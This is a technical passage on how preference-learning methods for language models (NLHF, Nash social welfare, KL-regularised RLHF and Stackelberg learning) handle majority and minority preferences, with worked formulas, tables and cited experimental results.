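NLHF randomises when every response would lose a majority vote to some other response. Nash social welfare randomises when splitting probability among several responses raises the product of the parties' utilities, which can happen even if there is a Condorcet winner. A trained model may also randomise because the KL penalty keeps it close to a reference policy that already gave varied answers.

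### Avoiding defeat and sharing benefit

Every response in a von Neumann winner ties with the whole lottery, so a von Neumann winner can't mix exactly two responses unless they tie with each other. If a lottery gives A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, A's margin against the lottery is $(1-p)\,M(A,B)$, which is zero only if A and B tie. So without a KL penalty, NLHF can't split its answers between the two sides of a 51/49 vote in any proportion.

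Nash social welfare splits the probability between the sides, because each side gains from having some of it. With $M$ parties, it never needs to mix more than $M$ responses to a prompt. The product it maximises depends on the policy only through the parties' expected utilities, and some mixture of at most $M$ responses achieves the best combination of those utilities.

NLHF's reason for randomising is harder to apply after training. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a predictable player, but people who ask a language model questions aren't trying to beat it. The remaining argument is about voting, because no other lottery would beat the von Neumann winner in more than half of the comparisons on average.

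### How the KL penalty causes mixing

Munos and colleagues' regularised game has a single equilibrium. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, a note mainly about a different training algorithm, give the equation that it satisfies:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the reference policy, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write the same condition in terms of log-probabilities and call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

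With two responses, the equation has a simple solution. Suppose a share $w$ of people prefer A to B, and the policy gives A with probability $p$. Then

$$P(A \succ \pi) = \tfrac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,w, \qquad P(B \succ \pi) = p\,(1-w) + \tfrac{1-p}{2}$$

The difference between these is $w - \tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} + \frac{w - \tfrac12}{\tau}$$

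The log-odds of the majority's response therefore equal its log-odds under the reference policy plus $1/\tau$ times the amount by which the majority's share exceeds one half. If each answer has many wordings and people care only about the answer, the same formula holds for each answer's total probability across its wordings.

The table shows how often the model gives the majority's response when the reference policy gives both responses equally often.

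| Penalty $\tau$ | 51% majority | 55% majority | 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 0.008 | 78% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Developers have used penalties at the lower end of this range. Munos and colleagues tried four values between 0.005 and 0.02 and chose 0.008. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.001. They selected settings by how often a preference model preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. At 0.001, the minority's response almost disappears even when the vote is nearly tied.

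Whatever share the minority gets under NLHF isn't fair in any useful sense. For a 49% minority to get its response 49% of the time from an even reference policy, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.25, roughly 30 times the value Munos and colleagues chose. At that value, a 10% minority would get its response about 17% of the time.

The reference policy, which reflects what the model learned before preference training, can affect the result far more than the annotators' votes do. If it outputs B 99 times as often as A, and a 51% majority prefers A, then with $\tau = 0.01$ the trained model outputs A less than 3% of the time.

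Adding the same penalty to Nash social welfare has much less effect in this case. If each group values its own response at 1 and the other at 0, the policy that maximises $\sum_i w_i \log U_i(\pi) - 0.01\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)$ gives A about half the time, even with the 99-to-1 reference policy. The logarithm falls steeply as a group's utility approaches zero, so a weak penalty can't push either group's utility close to zero. However, the two penalties aren't on the same scale, because one is weighed against a probability of winning and the other against the logarithm of utility.

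A KL penalty also makes standard RLHF randomise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with penalty strength $\beta$, the last term in the log-odds becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. For a close vote this is about $4(w-\tfrac12)/\beta$, so a penalty in NLHF has roughly the same effect as one four times as large in RLHF. Munos and colleagues' experiment used penalties of 0.008 for NLHF and 0.05 for RLHF. With these settings and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, a response preferred by 51% of voters would be produced 78% of the time under NLHF and 69% under RLHF.

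### Fairness before and after the draw

Suppose two people want the same indivisible object. Tossing a coin gives each an equal chance, but one of them still gets nothing. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss can be better than giving the object to one of them outright, because it gives the other a fair chance. His argument is about fairness before the draw, so someone who cares only about who ends up with the object would see no difference.

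Nash social welfare, as defined so far, measures fairness before the draw, because it calculates each party's expected utility and then takes the logarithm. Reversing the order gives a different objective:

$$\text{before: } \sum_i w_i \log\!\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)\,u_i(y)\Big) \qquad\quad \text{after: } \sum_y \pi(y) \sum_i w_i \log u_i(y)$$

The "after" version never needs to randomise. It scores each response separately and averages the scores, so always giving the highest-scoring response is at least as good as any mixture.

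In the earlier example, the lopsided response L is worth 5 and 1 to two equal parties, and the even response E is worth 2.5 to each. If welfare is measured before the draw, the best policy gives L a third of the time and E otherwise. If it is measured after the draw, the best policy always gives E, because the parties' utilities are then always equal.

Judging only the final outcome can be too cautious. In the 51/49 population, A leaves one group with zero and B leaves the other with zero, so both score minus infinity. Any compromise worth more than zero to everyone therefore beats both, even if it is worth only 0.01. Most people would surely prefer a roughly even chance of a response worth 1 to that.

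NLHF's guarantee that the lottery is unbeaten also applies only before the draw. In the earlier uneven cycle, whichever colour the model gives, at least 60% of people would have preferred one particular other colour.

The two rules evaluate lotteries differently, even for one person. Suppose someone values three answers at 1, 0.4 and 0, and compares the middle answer with a lottery that gives the best answer 45% of the time and the worst 55%. Under Nash social welfare, the lottery is worth 0.45, so it ranks above the middle answer. NLHF instead counts how often the person would prefer the middle answer to the one drawn. That happens 55% of the time, so the middle answer ranks higher. Neither calculation accounts for a dislike of uncertainty itself.

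Horwitz and colleagues object to NLHF's averaging for a related reason. Two policies can win equally often even though one occasionally produces a terrible answer. They replace the average payoff with a risk measure from finance that can put extra weight on bad results. For example, suppose an opponent gives X or Y with equal probability. One response always beats X and always loses to Y, while another wins half the time against each. Both score ½ under NLHF, but the second ranks higher under a cautious risk measure.

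Horwitz and colleagues report that their method improves safety without a statistically significant fall in the preference win rate. However, they focus on uncertainty about the opponent's response, and that version still averages the payoff over people within each comparison. A 51–49 vote therefore counts the same whether the 49% are mildly disappointed or find the response useless. Their framework can also apply the risk measure across annotators, which would come closer to protecting people who are outvoted.

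### One answer or many

The practical value of a lottery depends on how many draws there are and who shares them. If a million people ask the question with the 51/49 split and the model draws separately for each person, about 49% of B's supporters get B. If the model makes one draw and publishes the answer for everyone, either all of B's supporters get B or none do. Each person's chance of getting their preferred answer is the same in both cases, but separate draws avoid the outcome where none of B's supporters get B.

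Separate draws also even out for someone who asks many questions. Suppose a person is on the 49% side of ten questions. NLHF without a penalty never gives them their preferred answer. With a 51/49 lottery on each question, they get it about five times on average, and the chance of never getting it is only about 0.1%.

A user who can ask again has even more to gain from a lottery. A supporter of B who asks the same question three times has an 87% chance of seeing B at least once, and can ignore the other answers. If the model always gives A, asking again is pointless. For a joke or a poem, a lottery can therefore be a simple form of personalisation, because the user makes the final choice.

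Pásztor and colleagues consider the randomness of NLHF's equilibrium undesirable in applications that need consistency and reliability. Two people who find that the same model gave them opposite advice may trust neither answer, even if the lottery was fair.

### Stackelberg learning: a second answer instead of a lottery

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), which can remove the need for a lottery by letting the players move in turn. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. A policy called the Leader gives a response, and a second policy, the Follower, sees that response and tries to improve on it. Without a penalty, the Leader's problem is

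$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\,\min_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

In NLHF, the opponent chooses without seeing which response the lottery produced. Here the Follower sees it, so randomising cannot protect the Leader. The objective is an average of each response's worst head-to-head result, so the Leader can do no better than always giving the response whose worst result is best. In the uneven cycle, the worst results are 40% for red, 35% for green and 25% for blue, so the Leader gives red. The Follower answers red with green, green with blue and blue with red. With KL penalties, both policies can randomise again, and the solution is unique.

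This is useful if a user keeps asking for another answer. Pásztor and colleagues consider an equal three-way cycle in which the first answer is equally likely to be any of the three. With NLHF's lottery, a user has a 56% chance of having seen their favourite after two answers and a 70% chance after three. With a Leader and Follower, the chance is 67% after two and 100% after three, because the Follower moves around the cycle. In the uneven cycle, the Leader and Follower show 40% of people their favourite colour first, 75% within two answers and everyone within three, while NLHF's lottery reaches about 69% within three.

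In the equal cycle, though, the advantage comes entirely from not repeating answers. A model that sampled from NLHF's lottery without repeating a response would also reach 67% and 100%. But language models can reword the same answer indefinitely, so training a Follower to give an answer that differs in substance may still be worthwhile.

SLHF also doesn't help the minority in the 51/49 population. The Leader gives A, and the Follower's best reply is to give A again, because A ties with itself while B would lose to it. The same happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner. A supporter of B would never see B, however many times they asked for an improvement. So SLHF helps users find their own favourite when majority preferences form a cycle, but not when they belong to a minority that always loses.

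To test the method, Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. A preference model compared the responses. The Leader's responses were about even with Nash-MD's, winning 50.3% of the time, while the Follower's improved versions beat Nash-MD's 59.4% of the time.

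The Follower had a second attempt, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But Pásztor and colleagues also asked the other models to improve their own responses. The preference model preferred the second attempt 60.6% of the time for SLHF, against 49.3% for Nash-MD and 40.3% for a model trained with standard RLHF. Training a model to improve a given answer therefore seems to help.

These results don't show that the preferences contained cycles. If the Leader had found a Condorcet winner for every prompt, the Follower could not have beaten it more than half the time. But the Follower could also have done so if the Leader had not finished learning.

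A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges pairs of answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, accuracy fell from 71.7% for the Leader to 61.9% for the Follower. A second answer that people are more likely to prefer may therefore follow the user's instructions less precisely.

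### Sharing across prompts without chance

Zhong and colleagues analyse Nash social welfare only for deterministic policies. With one prompt, this restriction has the same effect as judging fairness after the draw. L and E can no longer share the probability, so the model always gives E. In the 51/49 population, the rule can't choose between A and B unless adding a constant makes all the utilities positive. It then picks A, and the minority never gets its preferred response.

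With several prompts, the parties can share in another way, because the product uses each party's average utility over all of them.

Suppose a 51% group and a 49% group want different responses to each of two equally common prompts. The first prompt matters more to the 51% group, and the second to the 49% group. Each group gets a utility of 1 from its preferred response on the prompt that matters more to it, 0.4 from its preferred response on the other prompt, and 0 from a response it doesn't want.

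| Policy | Average utility of the 51% group | Average utility of the 49% group |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann winner: the 51% group wins both prompts | 0.7 | 0 |
| A 51/49 lottery on each prompt | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Nash social welfare: each group wins its key prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Nash policy is deterministic, and both groups do much better under it than with separate lotteries. It remains the best policy even if randomising is allowed. Letting the 51% group win both prompts gives an average utility ratio, relative to the Nash policy, of 0.51 × 0.7/0.5 ≈ 0.71, and letting the 49% group win both gives about 0.69. Swapping the key prompts gives 0.4. These ratios are all below 1, so no mixture can do better either.

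The model can still answer one prompt at a time. At the optimum, it gives each prompt the response with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{U_i(\pi)}\,u_i(y),$$

where $U_i(\pi)$ is party $i$'s average utility over all prompts. A party that does badly overall therefore has more influence on each answer. On the second prompt, the 51% group's response scores 0.51/0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.41 and the 49% group's scores 0.49/0.5 × 1 = 0.98, so the 49% group wins.

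Randomising is useful only on prompts where two responses have equal scores. With $M$ parties, there is always a best policy that randomises on at most $M-1$ prompts, however many there are. For example, if two prompts mattered equally to both groups, the model could give the 51% group its preferred response to the first prompt every time and to the second only 2% of the time. With 100 such prompts, it could give the 51% group its preferred response on 51 and the other group its preferred response on 49, without randomising. Zhong and colleagues' restriction to deterministic policies therefore matters less when there are many prompts and few parties.

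This trade isn't possible in NLHF, because the equilibrium has to be unbeaten on every prompt separately. When preferences form a cycle, using different fixed responses on different prompts would not help, since each would still lose to another response on its own prompt. Zhong and colleagues therefore allow randomised policies when they compute a von Neumann winner.

NLHF can still give each group its key prompt if people's choices are noisy enough. The 51% group cares less about the second prompt, so some of its members choose the other group's response there by mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with $\eta$ below about 9.8, enough of them do so to give the 49% group a majority on that prompt. When choices are more consistent, the 51% group wins both prompts again.

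Sharing across prompts is fair to groups on average, but not necessarily to each user. A member of the 49% group who only asks the first prompt always gets the response they dislike, and may take little comfort in other members getting the response they prefer on the second. A lottery on each prompt would give that person a 49% chance of getting their preferred response, but would leave both groups worse off overall.
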